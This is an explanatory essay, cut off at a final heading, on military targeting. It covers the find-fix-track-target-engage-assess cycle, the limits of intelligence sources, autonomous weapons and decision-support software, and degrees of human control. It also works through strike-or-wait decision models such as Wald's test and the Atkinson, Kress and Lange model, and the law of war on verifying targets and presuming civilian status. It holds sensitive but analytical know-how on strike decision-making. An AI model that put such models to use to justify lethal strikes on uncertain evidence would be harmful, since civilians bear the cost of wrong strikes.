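# Human control and intelligence gathering in autonomous weapons targeting decisions

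## How armed forces find, approve and strike a target

In military use, targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it, and checking afterwards what the attack did. The process begins well before anyone fires and involves intelligence analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders as well as the crew who release the weapon. Software now does some of this work, and some weapons can carry out the last steps without an operator. Arguments about human control of weapons are therefore partly about where in the process people make decisions and what they know at that point.

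In a hypothetical case, the crew of a drone armed with a missile is watching a man in a walled yard at the edge of a town. An informant says he makes bombs. A phone that analysts link to earlier bombings is somewhere in or near the yard. Two other people have gone into the house and only one has come out. A car has just pulled up at the gate, and the man may leave in it within minutes.

The commander can order a strike, which may prevent the next bomb but may also kill the wrong man, or kill others still in the house along with the right one. A strike can't be undone, and even one that kills only the right man destroys intelligence, because he can no longer be questioned and his phone may burn with him. The commander can instead keep watching and perhaps learn who the man is and who supplies him. But the man may drive into a crowded market where the crew lose him, and the drone can't watch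 anyone else in the meantime. A raid to capture him would preserve what he knows, but it needs soldiers within reach, puts them in danger, and can turn into a gunfight in which bystanders die. The commander can also let him go, which does very little harm if he is not a threat but possibly a great deal if he is.

American doctrine covers most of these drawbacks. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a commander facing a fleeting target weighs the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and the disruption of diverting aircraft from other missions, against the danger of leaving the target alone. The sample target file in the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) includes an "intelligence gain loss statement", a note of what information an attack would yield or destroy, with a recommendation on whether to go ahead. Neither manual assigns weights to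 these factors. Deciding how much longer to watch a target, at the risk of losing him, is a separate mathematical problem.

The crew may also be sure they have identified the right person but lack permission to strike. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the United Kingdom controls that permission. A directive defines who or what counts as a target and who may take which decisions. Rules of engagement set the circumstances in which troops may use force, and separate lists name places they may not strike or may strike only under restrictions. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians but not every attack in which civilians may die. Staff therefore have to estimate and reduce that risk, and someone with the authority has to accept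 what remains. For the most sensitive targets, a minister or senior official has to make that decision and cannot delegate it.

### The targeting cycle, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a targeting cycle with six phases: setting the commander's objectives, choosing targets, choosing the means, getting the commander's approval, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. The mission phase contains a shorter sequence, the one that matters most for the man in the yard: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

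Finding a target means only noticing that something might be one. Here the first signs came from the informant's tip and the phone. Staff then decide whether the possible target needs action at short notice or can wait for the slower planning process. If it turns out not to be a target, they discard it or put it on the no-strike list. If they can't tell, they keep looking.

In the fix step, the crew and analysts use additional sensors to confirm who the man is and exactly where he is. This should produce positive identification (the judgment that the person or object in view is the intended lawful target), a location precise enough to act on, and an estimate of how long the opportunity will last. The car at the gate affects that estimate. Most of the difficulty in this case is in the identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list visual recognition, electronic signals and friend-or-foe systems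 among the ways to identify a target, but these seem better suited to telling one aircraft from another than to telling a bomb-maker from his brother.

Tracking means keeping the target in view. If the crew lose him, they go back to the fix step and possibly to the beginning. So if the car disappears under a covered market and a similar car comes out, the crew can no longer rely much on the earlier identification.

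In the step called "target", people decide whether to act and how. Staff check that an attack would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that the target is not on a list that rules out the attack. They also estimate the harm to civilians and compare options, and then someone with the authority approves one or none. This can take a long time, so staff often start while the earlier steps are still going on.

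Engaging means passing the order to the crew, who carry it out. The crew keep checking what they see during the attack, in case a child walks into the yard. Assessment starts with a quick look at whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, and a confirmed miss can lead to a second attack. A fuller review of whether the strike served its purpose comes later, and the process is a cycle because the findings shape the next round of choices.

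In practice the steps overlap. An aircraft that carries both cameras and weapons may find and fix a target almost at once, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that approval may then take much less time too. Time pressure therefore shortens the checks that most resemble deliberation.

### Planned strikes and strikes at short notice

The man in the yard is a short-notice target. Military writers call attacking such targets dynamic targeting, and they call planned strikes deliberate targeting. In a planned strike, staff identify and locate the target days or weeks ahead, study it, and either schedule the attack or keep it ready until an opportunity comes. Short-notice targets turn up too late for the current plan, which usually covers about 24 hours. Some are complete surprises, while others are people or objects that a force has known about for years without knowing where they were.

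The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to both kinds, but acknowledge that staff may describe a short-notice target in less detail before the attack. They count a target as ready when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, which leaves open how much is enough. They also recognise time-sensitive targets, which are either so dangerous or so valuable and fleeting that forces put off other work to attack them. Only the overall commander may put a target in this class, and doing so means accepting a higher risk.

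Planned strikes get more preparation than short-notice ones, but they are not necessarily safer, because that preparation can go out of date. In a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, since replaced, Italy held that the requirement to always make the positive identification during the mission phase applies only to short-notice targets. On that reading, a planned strike can rest on an identification made well before the aircraft took off.

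The number of targets also matters. Tollast and colleagues contrast counterterrorism, where a force might mount a planned operation every few weeks and short-notice ones several times a day, with large wars, which may involve hundreds of targets a day. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, according to some reports. Tollast and colleagues attribute that pace to decades of accumulated data. One European general spoke of wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day. No force watches 3,000 sites as closely as the crew in the example watches one yard, and much of the interest in software comes from that gap.

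### Find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse

Counterterrorism forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used another version of the cycle: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse. "Finish" normally means kill or capture. The first steps are similar to those of the other sequence, but instead of ending with an assessment of whether the strike worked, this version continues with soldiers searching the site, collecting phones, papers and computers, and questioning prisoners. Analysts then turn what the soldiers bring back into leads for the next operation.

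The U.S. Army treats exploitation and analysis as the main effort of this cycle. It concludes that killing people will not by itself make a force more effective against a network, and that capturing them for interrogation is normally better. *F3EA*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, describes this as a shift from "targeting for effect to targeting to learn".

This changes the choice in the yard, because the man is more useful alive and with his phone intact. There is also more reason to wait. The find step may last days or weeks while analysts map the people around him, partly from his pattern of life, the record of where he normally goes and whom he meets. Once they know where he will be and when, the process speeds up because he may move again.

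Faint and Harris (2012), who were both US Army officers with special operations experience, define "finish" broadly in *F3EAD* to include prosecuting a suspect in court or disrupting a courier network. They also defend an extra final step, "disseminate", which some units omit, arguing that everyone shares information anyway. Faint and Harris think these units end up keeping what they learn to themselves.

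They call the method a revolution and cite the success of the units that use it as proof that it works, but this is weak evidence without a comparison. In a 2014 comment under the article, a reader named Keith Dear objected that enthusiasts overpromise and that the method, because it feeds itself, keeps running even while it under-delivers. He has a point, because a process that generates its own next targets will look busy whether or not the enemy is getting weaker. The U.S. Army does ask units to look beyond the number of people killed or captured to slower signs, such as whether local people behave differently towards its forces or offer better information.

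### What each source of information can establish

Both cycles depend on intelligence, and each kind provides different information. An intercepted signal can show where a phone is but may not show who is holding it. A drone can film the man from the yard to the market and record everyone he meets on the way, but the video may not reveal his name. An informant can report what the man intends, which no camera can show, but often can't say exactly where he is. Informants also make mistakes, and some lie, so the U.S. Army recommends that a target file note how reliable the source is for each report that comes from a person.

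Still images from satellites or aircraft show the layout of the compound, the buildings next door and the vehicles outside when the picture was taken. They can't show what happened an hour later, and a building's use can change after it is photographed. The army's sample file has a field for the date of the latest intelligence, which offers some protection against relying on outdated images. Captured phones and papers can reveal names, payments and connections that aren't visible from the air. But forces have to seize them first, usually in a raid, and a list of contacts doesn't explain why those people were in contact. The material also becomes less useful once the man's associates hear of his capture and change their habits.

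The standard remedy is to combine sources, and the U.S. Army holds that surveillance works far better when other intelligence directs it. That is surely right as advice on where to point a camera, but when one source directs the others, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are all correct, because a mistake in the first may have misled the rest. If the phone signal led the drone to the yard, clear video of a man there does not independently confirm that he owns the phone, still less that he makes bombs. The informant would add confirmation only if he had reached his conclusion some other way.

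### Where software and autonomous weapons come in

Armed forces use computers in this process in two main ways. A decision-support system is software that identifies, ranks or recommends targets, while a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has activated it. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) quotes the US Defense Department's definition of such a weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

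Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The US definition depends mainly on what the operator does and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An autonomous weapon does not have to contain any artificial intelligence, and some people count landmines as one. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive containing the US definition be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

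According to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), an autonomous weapon works only in the mission phase of the targeting cycle, where it identifies, selects and attacks targets. Decision-support software can help in almost any phase, by listing candidate targets before the mission, tracking a chosen person's phone during it, or estimating the damage afterwards.

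In the invented case, the crew might be watching the man because a decision-support system flagged his movements as similar to those of known suspects. A person would still have to decide whether to strike him. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance on a description of a type of target, and the weapon's sensors later match that description to a particular object or person. A wrong recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it, but a wrong match leads to an attack unless something interrupts it.

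Three phrases describe how involved a person is in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person approves the attack or can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first phrase to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised weapons, which count as autonomous even though a person supervises them. People disagree about how much control each arrangement really gives a person.

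The labels also describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, a human operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has detected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself.

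## Deciding whether to strike now or wait for more information

If the commander in the invented case watches the yard for another hour, the man may drive away or his next bomb may go off. The commander has to weigh that risk against what the crew might learn, especially anything that could change the decision. Waiting gains nothing if the commander would order the strike whatever the video showed.

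Decision theorists call the gain from learning more before acting the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines it as the benefit of learning how some uncertainty turns out before choosing, and analysts usually measure it as the improvement in the expected result. A report that could not change the choice has a value of zero. The information can come from a sensor or from a person, such as a second analyst who reviews the video, but this review also takes time.

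### The bin Laden raid as a timing problem

In spring 2011, American officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Much of the evidence also fitted another terrorist leader, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports the estimates President Obama heard. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95 percent, and the CIA's Michael Morell put it at 60 percent. Most of the others said about 80 percent, and a few said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that the discussion left him more confused, and he settled on a 50-50 chance.

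Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that, for a decision made today, a spread of probabilities is equivalent to a single number, the average weighted by how credible each estimate is. The plain average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is about 69 percent. They would give less weight to the lowest figure, which came from a "red team" told to argue against the evidence. Averaging makes sense here because the officials had all seen much the same intelligence. If each had found separate evidence, the combined figure should have been higher than the average. Starting from even odds, two independent findings that would each justify an estimate of 80 percent together justify about 94 percent.

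But even a good estimate doesn't tell a president whether to wait. For that, Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to add how far the estimate could move within, say, a month. They invent three forecasts, all of which start from a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is there. They attach no costs to them, but suppose that raiding the wrong house and failing to raid the right one are equally bad, and that each counts as 1. A raid today then has an expected cost of 0.30, and the value of a month's delay looks like this:

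| What the month may bring | Expected cost after the month | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new: the estimate ends at 60, 70 or 80 percent, each equally likely | 0.30 | 0 |
| Minor evidence: a 5 percent chance of ruling him out, 75 percent of rising to 80, 20 percent of falling to 50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Possibly decisive evidence: a 15 percent chance of ruling him out, 35 percent of confirming him, 50 percent of no change | 0.15 | 0.15 |

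The gain comes entirely from the chance of learning that he was not there, because only that news would have stopped the raid. (At 50 percent, raiding and not raiding are equally good.) Confirming that he was there has no value in this calculation because the raid would have gone ahead anyway.

The table leaves out the danger of delay. As the weeks passed, bin Laden became more likely to notice that someone was watching the compound, and Obama reportedly worried about this. Friedman and Zeckhauser think that by April 2011 the agencies may have tried nearly everything that could tell them more. If so, the president's situation was closer to the first row of the table than to the last, and the analysts' low confidence was not by itself a reason to wait. Bin Laden was there, but one success can't show which estimate was best.

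### Wald's test

In Abbottabad, the choice was whether to wait for about a month of further work. More often, reports come in one at a time, and commanders must decide whether to act after each one. The mathematics of when to stop collecting information and act is called optimal stopping. An important early result came from weapons testing in the Second World War.

A captain in the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending a firing trial early once the result was clear. Accounts of the trial differ. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) describes a question about anti-aircraft fire at an approaching dive bomber, while the economist Milton Friedman remembered a comparison of two projectile designs, in a passage reproduced in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The problem went to statisticians at Columbia University,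 and one of them, Abraham Wald, solved it in 1943. The American authorities thought the solution useful enough to keep from the enemy for a time. Wald published it in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester calculates how probable all the results so far would be if the first hypothesis were true, and divides that by how probable they would be if the second were true. The tester accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio is high enough, accepts the second if it is low enough, and otherwise takes another observation. The tester sets the two limits according to how often they are willing to be wrong in each direction. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

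This is close to the commander's problem, except that a bomb-maker may finish his bomb while the commander waits, whereas nothing gets worse on a firing range while the tester waits for the next shot.

### A model with a deadline

*When is Information Sufficient for Action* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) adds a deadline to the choice between striking now and waiting for more information. It opens with the bin Laden raid, but its main example is a terrorist plot.

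In one model of this decision, a target hides in one of n places and stays there. The searcher receives tips at random times and can't speed them up. Each tip names one place and is right with probability q, and a wrong tip is equally likely to name any of the other places. Meanwhile, the target is preparing an attack, which he launches as soon as it is ready, also at a random time. That moment can instead represent his disappearance. The searcher may strike one place at any point. If the target is there, the search ends without loss. If not, the target realises he is being hunted and attacks at once with whatever he has ready, which also ends the search.

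Two ratios describe the pressure on the searcher:

- ρ (rho) is the rate at which the attack approaches divided by the rate at which tips arrive. When ρ is 0.1, ten tips arrive on average in the time the plot takes to mature. The chance that the attack comes before the next tip is ρ/(1 + ρ), or about 9 percent.
- α (alpha) is the cost of a mature attack divided by the cost of striking the wrong place. The wrong strike counts as 1, so α = 2 means that the attack would be twice as bad.

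After each tip the searcher revises the probability of every place by Bayes' rule. The strength of a tip is

γ = q(n − 1)/(1 − q),

which is how many times likelier a tip is to name a place if the target is there than if he is somewhere else. If place i had probability pᵢ and a tip names it, its new probability is

γpᵢ / (γpᵢ + 1 − pᵢ).

Dividing by the same denominator lowers the probability of every other place. With two houses and tips that are right 80 percent of the time, γ is 4. The searcher starts at 50 percent for each house, and a first tip for one house raises its probability to 80 percent. A second tip for the same house raises it to 94 percent, but a tip for the other house returns both to 50 percent.

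The searcher then compares the cost of striking with the cost of waiting. Write p₁ for the probability of the likeliest place and C(p) for the expected cost when the searcher makes the best choices from now on. Then

C(p) = the smaller of 1 − p₁ and [ρ/(1 + ρ)]·α + [1/(1 + ρ)]·Σ rᵢC(p⁺ⁱ).

The first quantity, 1 − p₁, is the chance that a strike now would hit the wrong place. The rest is the expected loss from waiting. With probability ρ/(1 + ρ), the attack comes before the next tip and the loss is α. Otherwise a tip arrives, which names place i with probability rᵢ = qpᵢ + (1 − q)(1 − pᵢ)/(n − 1), and the searcher faces the same choice again with the revised probabilities p⁺ⁱ. Because C appears on both sides of the equation, working out the value of waiting for one tip also requires working out what to do after that tip and any later ones.

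Waiting always carries a loss of at least αρ/(1 + ρ), even if the next tip is infallible. The searcher should therefore strike once the chance of error is below that figure. With ρ = 0.1 and α = 1, this happens at about 91 percent certainty, and beyond that point no source is good enough to justify waiting.

### Two places, and why a better source can mean a longer wait

With only two possible places, the best policy is to wait until the probability of the likelier one reaches a threshold, then strike. The threshold falls as the attack becomes more damaging or more imminent. If waiting is dangerous enough and the tips are poor enough, the threshold falls to 50 percent, and the searcher should strike immediately, even if both places are equally likely.

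A more reliable source has the opposite effect and raises the threshold, because its next report is more worth waiting for. Suppose the searcher already puts 80 percent probability on one of two houses, with ρ = 0.1 and α = 1. Striking now has an expected loss of 0.20. If the source is right only 55 percent of the time, its next tip is too weak to change the searcher's choice of house, so waiting only adds the risk of an attack and raises the expected loss to 0.27. If the source is right 95 percent of the time, the searcher would follow the next tip wherever it pointed and be wrong only 5 percent of the time. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.14, including the risk of attack, and is better than striking now.

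Tips from a good source also reach a high threshold faster, so the two effects oppose each other. Atkinson and colleagues find that when tips come much more often than attacks, the average number of tips the searcher collects can at first rise as the source improves, but it falls to one when the source is nearly perfect.

### Many places: one tip or two?

With two houses, every wrong tip names the same wrong house, and a few of them in a row can look convincing. With a great many places the wrong tips scatter, and two of them will hardly ever agree. In the limit of infinitely many places, a second tip for the same place proves that the target is there. The searcher then has three policies worth considering, with these expected costs:

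- Strike blindly, before any tip: 1
- Strike after one tip: (ρα + 1 − q)/(1 + ρ)
- Wait for a matching tip: α[1 − (q/(q + ρ))²]

The last formula has a square because the searcher needs two correct tips before the attack. Each time, the chance that a correct tip comes first is q/(q + ρ).

Take a source that is right 80 percent of the time and let ρ be 0.1. The costs are then:

| α (attack compared with wrong strike) | Strike blindly | Strike after one tip | Wait for a matching tip |
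|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 2.10 |

The searcher should wait for confirmation if the attack is about as bad as a mistaken strike, but act on the first tip if the attack is twice as bad. The switch comes near α = 1.53. A searcher who strikes after one tip hits the wrong place 18 percent of the time and suffers the attack 9 percent of the time. One who waits for a match never hits the wrong place but suffers the attack 21 percent of the time. In every hundred cases, waiting therefore prevents 18 wrong strikes but allows 12 more attacks, so it is better only if an attack is less than about one and a half times as bad as a wrong strike.

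With only two houses and the same figures, at α = 1, the answer reverses: striking after the first tip gives an expected loss of 0.27, slightly lower than the 0.28 from waiting until one house is two tips ahead. A second tip that matches the first still leaves a 6 percent chance that the house is the wrong one, and a second tip that contradicts the first puts the searcher back at the beginning.

In the last row of the table, striking a place at random, with no hope of hitting the right one, leads to a smaller loss than waiting for a single tip. This seemingly absurd result follows from the model's assumption that a wrong strike provokes the target into an early, weaker attack that replaces the full one. The loss of 1 already includes the harm from that weaker attack. Some real plots might work like this, but in others the bomber would carry on as planned, and striking blindly would be disastrous.

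### Three places or more

Real cases usually fall between two places and infinitely many, where the simple threshold no longer determines when to strike. In one of Atkinson and colleagues' examples, with four places, the searcher should strike when the probabilities are about 32, 25, 25 and 19 percent, but wait when they are 37, 37, 13 and 13, even though the best candidate is more likely in the second case. In the first case, a tip for a runner-up would only bring it level with the leader, so no single tip could improve the choice. In the second, a tip for either of the tied places would separate them.

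A rule based on the most likely place's lead over the second most likely also fails. In an example with three places, the searcher should strike when the probabilities are 56, 38 and 6 percent but wait when they are 51, 24 and 24 percent, even though the lead is larger in the second case. A policy that orders a strike at a fixed level of certainty, such as 90 percent, may have other advantages, but in general it will not give the lowest expected cost.

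The full equation gets hard to solve when attacks are rare, so Atkinson and colleagues also tried a shortcut that compares striking now with striking after exactly one more tip, and repeats the comparison if waiting is better. Across 84,000 computed three-place scenarios, the shortcut gave the best action 97 percent of the time, and its average cost was within 1 percent of the minimum. The scenarios were generated from the model, not taken from records of real operations.

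A commander who uses the shortcut of asking only whether the next report would change the decision will sometimes strike too early, when there is still time to wait. Suppose the probabilities for three places are 70, 20 and 10 percent, the source is right 55 percent of the time, and the attack is unlikely to come soon and only half as bad as a wrong strike. No single tip could change which place is most likely, so one more tip has no value and the shortcut leads to a strike. But several more tips could change it, and there is time to collect them, so the best policy is to wait. In the worst of the three-place scenarios, the shortcut led to a loss of 0.27, compared with 0.13 for the best policy.

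### When the search continues after a wrong strike

Atkinson and colleagues also analyze a version in which the target does not react to a mistaken strike, perhaps because he did not notice it or is determined to finish his preparations. The searcher then rules out the empty place, divides its probability among the other places in proportion to their current probabilities, and continues searching. Each place has its own penalty, c, for a mistaken strike.

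If there is no time for more tips, the searcher should divide the harm a mistaken strike would do at each place by the probability that the target is there, then work through the places from the lowest result to the highest. The first place in that order is not always the likeliest. Suppose three houses have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a mistaken strike would do 1 unit of harm at the first or third but only 0.2 at the second. Starting with the second house gives an expected harm of 0.24, while starting with the likeliest gives 0.42. When tips are still coming in, the searcher should strike without waiting if the expected harm of the whole sequence is no more than the chance of an attack before the next tip times the damage it would do. Atkinson and colleagues think it reasonable to start with the same house in that case, but they have not proved it.

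In this version, a strike is also a way to gather information, because a mistake shows where the target isn't. Police can sensibly search this way because they can knock on a door and apologise, but it is a terrible way to use a missile, because a mistake would count as minor if it killed only a few people.

### How far the assumptions hold

The case for waiting depends heavily on the tips being independent. If an informant is repeating what he said yesterday, or two informants heard the same rumour, a matching tip is much weaker evidence. Such correlated errors are common in real surveillance. Atkinson and colleagues include a version in which some tips repeat the previous one. If half of all later tips in the many-places example are repeats, a second matching tip raises the probability from 80 to about 88 percent, instead of to certainty. Waiting longer therefore helps less, and a searcher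 who doesn't know about the repetition will strike with far too much confidence.

The model also leaves out scheduled readings from cameras and radar, because the searcher controls when those arrive. It fits informants and intercepted calls better than a drone circling one house.

The model requires the searcher to know q, ρ and α exactly. Suppose α is 2 and a commander believes that the source is right 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent. The commander strikes after one tip, expecting an 18 percent chance of hitting the wrong place when the chance is actually 36 percent. Waiting for a match would have been slightly better, at 0.53 against 0.55. Here a less reliable source is a reason to wait longer, unlike in the two-house example, because the searcher starts with no other evidence and the first tip deserves less trust. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that future work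 could have the searcher learn the source's reliability along the way. That would help most where searchers find out whether they were right, which they may not after an airstrike.

The rate of attack is probably even harder to know. In the basic model, the chance of an attack in the next hour stays the same however long the plot has been running. But a plot with well-defined stages becomes more dangerous near the end, so the searcher should accept less certainty as the date approaches. Atkinson and colleagues show how to include a changing rate in the equation, but someone still has to estimate that rate.

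An even larger assumption is that a target exists. In the basic model, the bomb-maker is certainly in one of the places, so every wrong tip is a mistake about where he is. In the yard, the informant may have made him up. Atkinson and colleagues deal with this in an appendix, where the searcher can also call off the search and must pay for each tip. Time passing without an attack is then evidence against a plot. If the searcher thinks there is an even chance that the plot exists, and a real plot would have an even chance of maturing before the next tip, then the arrival of a tip instead of an attack cuts the probability of a plot to one in three. This version lets the searcher conclude that there is nobody to strike, which the basic model does not, and it seems much closer to most decisions about suspected individuals.

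The model also assumes that no one tries to deceive. The target doesn't know what the searcher can do, and the informant reports as accurately as he can. Real targets move, plant false stories and learn what sort of evidence brings a strike. An informant with a grudge can name the same innocent family twice, and the rule that two matching tips amount to proof would then lead to a strike on their house. Atkinson and colleagues considered modelling the contest as a game between searcher and target but judged that it would quickly become unwieldy, because the model would have to include each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs. Their results are most trustworthy when the sources are separate and have no reason to lie, and when the searcher has some record of how often they were right before.

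### Can civilian deaths go on one scale?

Everything above depends on α, which puts a mistaken strike and a successful attack on the same scale. Atkinson and colleagues' penalty for a mistaken strike combines harm to bystanders, lost intelligence assets and political damage, so civilian deaths and political embarrassment differ only in amount. A strike on the right place carries no penalty, even if it harms people near the target.

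Many people would object to weighing the harm of a mistaken strike against the harm of waiting. They would say that killing an uninvolved family wrongs that family, and that preventing a bombing elsewhere doesn't cancel the wrong. The people at risk from a mistaken strike are often not the people the strike is meant to protect, and they haven't agreed to bear that risk. A ratio of harms also ignores the difference between killing people and failing to stop someone else from killing them, unless the person choosing the ratio accounts for it.

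The usual reply is that anyone who strikes on uncertain evidence makes such a trade. A force that strikes whenever it is at least 90 percent sure accepts up to one wrong strike for every nine right ones. If it demands 99 percent, it accepts up to one for every ninety-nine. Each threshold implies a value for α, even if nobody writes one down. The force could avoid the trade only by demanding complete certainty, but intelligence almost never provides that, so it would hardly ever strike and would leave other people exposed to attacks it might have prevented.

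The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason for commanders to state what their thresholds imply. But it doesn't follow that α should decide the matter. Someone can accept that a 95 percent rule will sometimes kill the wrong people and still refuse to lower the threshold just because the feared attack is large. In the many-places example, a large enough α makes it "optimal" to strike a place at random, which a fixed minimum level of confidence would forbid at any α. Such a minimum gives up some expected benefit, as the examples with three and four places show. But α is the easiest number in the model to exaggerate, and a minimum limits how much harm a frightened commander can justify by imagining a worse attack.

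## How sure an attacker must be before striking

International law or a government's own policy can set a minimum level of confidence for a strike. The law of war obliges attackers to check their targets and to treat people as civilians when in doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold. For counterterrorism strikes, the United States has added the standards of "near certainty" and "reasonable certainty", but it has not published a number for either.

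### Verification, doubt and cancellation

The main legal duties are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no rule protects it. For the man in the yard, that could mean comparing his face with a photograph in the file, finding out how old the informant's report is, and checking whether anyone else uses the phone.

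*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what it means in law, and identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. A force can do the first three well and still kill the wrong person. For example, it may have accurate information about a bomb-maker and a sound legal analysis, but mistake his brother for him.

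Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about his status. Article 52 has a narrower presumption for objects, covering only those normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school. Attackers who are unsure must presume that the enemy is not using such an object for military action. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so attackers who know a person's identity may also have to know what he is doing.

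The word "feasible" limits how hard the crew must look, but a person whose status is still in doubt after they have done so does not become a lawful target. If the only camera is too far away to show a man's face, the crew have not broken the duty to verify by failing to see it, but they must still presume he is a civilian.

Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Unlike the verification duty, which applies to planners and decision-makers, this provision doesn't specify who must act, which suggests that it also covers the crew. A pilot who sees children climbing into the car must therefore reconsider the attack, even if a general approved it an hour earlier.

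### Which states have to follow these rules

The Protocol had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. So the treaty bound none of the three states that went to war in February 2026. It also deals mainly with wars between states, while the invented case involves a suspected member of an armed group.

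Customary law fills part of this gap because it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It develops from what states do and accept as obligatory. Sari describes the duty to verify as customary. States agree less about the presumption of civilian status, which the United States rejected for years.

The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, held that customary law did not require attackers to presume that people or objects were protected. The department worried that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to neglect their duties towards civilians. On 31 July 2023 it reversed this position, which *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a post on the West Point law blog Articles of War, calls longstanding. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available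 at the time indicates a military objective. The department also added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets.

Some military lawyers disliked the change. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, another post in the series, a lawyer who has advised on targets objects that doubt almost always exists and that nobody can tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) considers the new interpretation significant but thinks it creates confusion about how to apply it.

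### What "feasible" means

A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Algeria similarly declared that what is feasible under Additional Protocol I depends on the circumstances and on the information and means available at the time (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database).

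The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists considerations that may affect how sure an attacker must be. They include how important and urgent it is to destroy the target, how conditions affect accuracy, how close civilians are, and how much a precaution would endanger the attacker's own forces. The ICRC acknowledges that the meaning of this standard remains controversial in many cases.

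The same evidence can be enough for one attacker and too little for another. A patrol under fire with one pair of binoculars may have seconds to judge whether a figure on a roof is shooting at them. A headquarters with a week to plan, a spare drone and an analyst who knows the suspect's face must use them, and an attack that skipped those checks could be unlawful even if the patrol's was not. A drone crew far from the fighting can't justify haste by citing danger to themselves, only the danger the target may pose to other people and the chance of losing him.

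This duty protects people less where sensors are scarce, because attackers can verify less about a target there. The presumption of civilian status matters more for people in those places.

### Whether the law sets a threshold

Read literally, Article 50 would protect a person whenever there was any doubt about their status, and hardly any attack on someone out of uniform would be lawful. Some states have rejected that reading. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. In 2003, the judges who convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo instead asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same information, could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant. Under either test,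 competent lawyers could disagree about whether an identification that is 80 percent certain is enough to justify an attack.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to setting a fixed threshold of certainty for attacks. They argue that such a threshold doesn't describe how forces choose targets and poorly serves the law's balance between military needs and the protection of civilians. A standard that varies with the situation would fit Atkinson and colleagues' model, in which no single percentage suits every case.

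But a sliding scale fits the ban on excessive civilian harm, which requires comparing harm with military advantage, better than it fits the ban on attacking civilians. No military gain makes it lawful to attack a civilian deliberately. If a more valuable target justified accepting more doubt about identity, a farmer who happened to look like a senior commander would have less protection than one who looked like a foot soldier. Time and danger are good reasons to expect less checking from some attackers than from others, but the supposed target's importance is a much weaker reason to accept doubt about his identity.

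A numerical threshold for certainty would give military lawyers a definite standard to explain to a commander. But staff would be tempted to report whatever figure met it, and the threshold would be of little use unless their estimates had a track record of accuracy.

### American rules for strikes outside war zones

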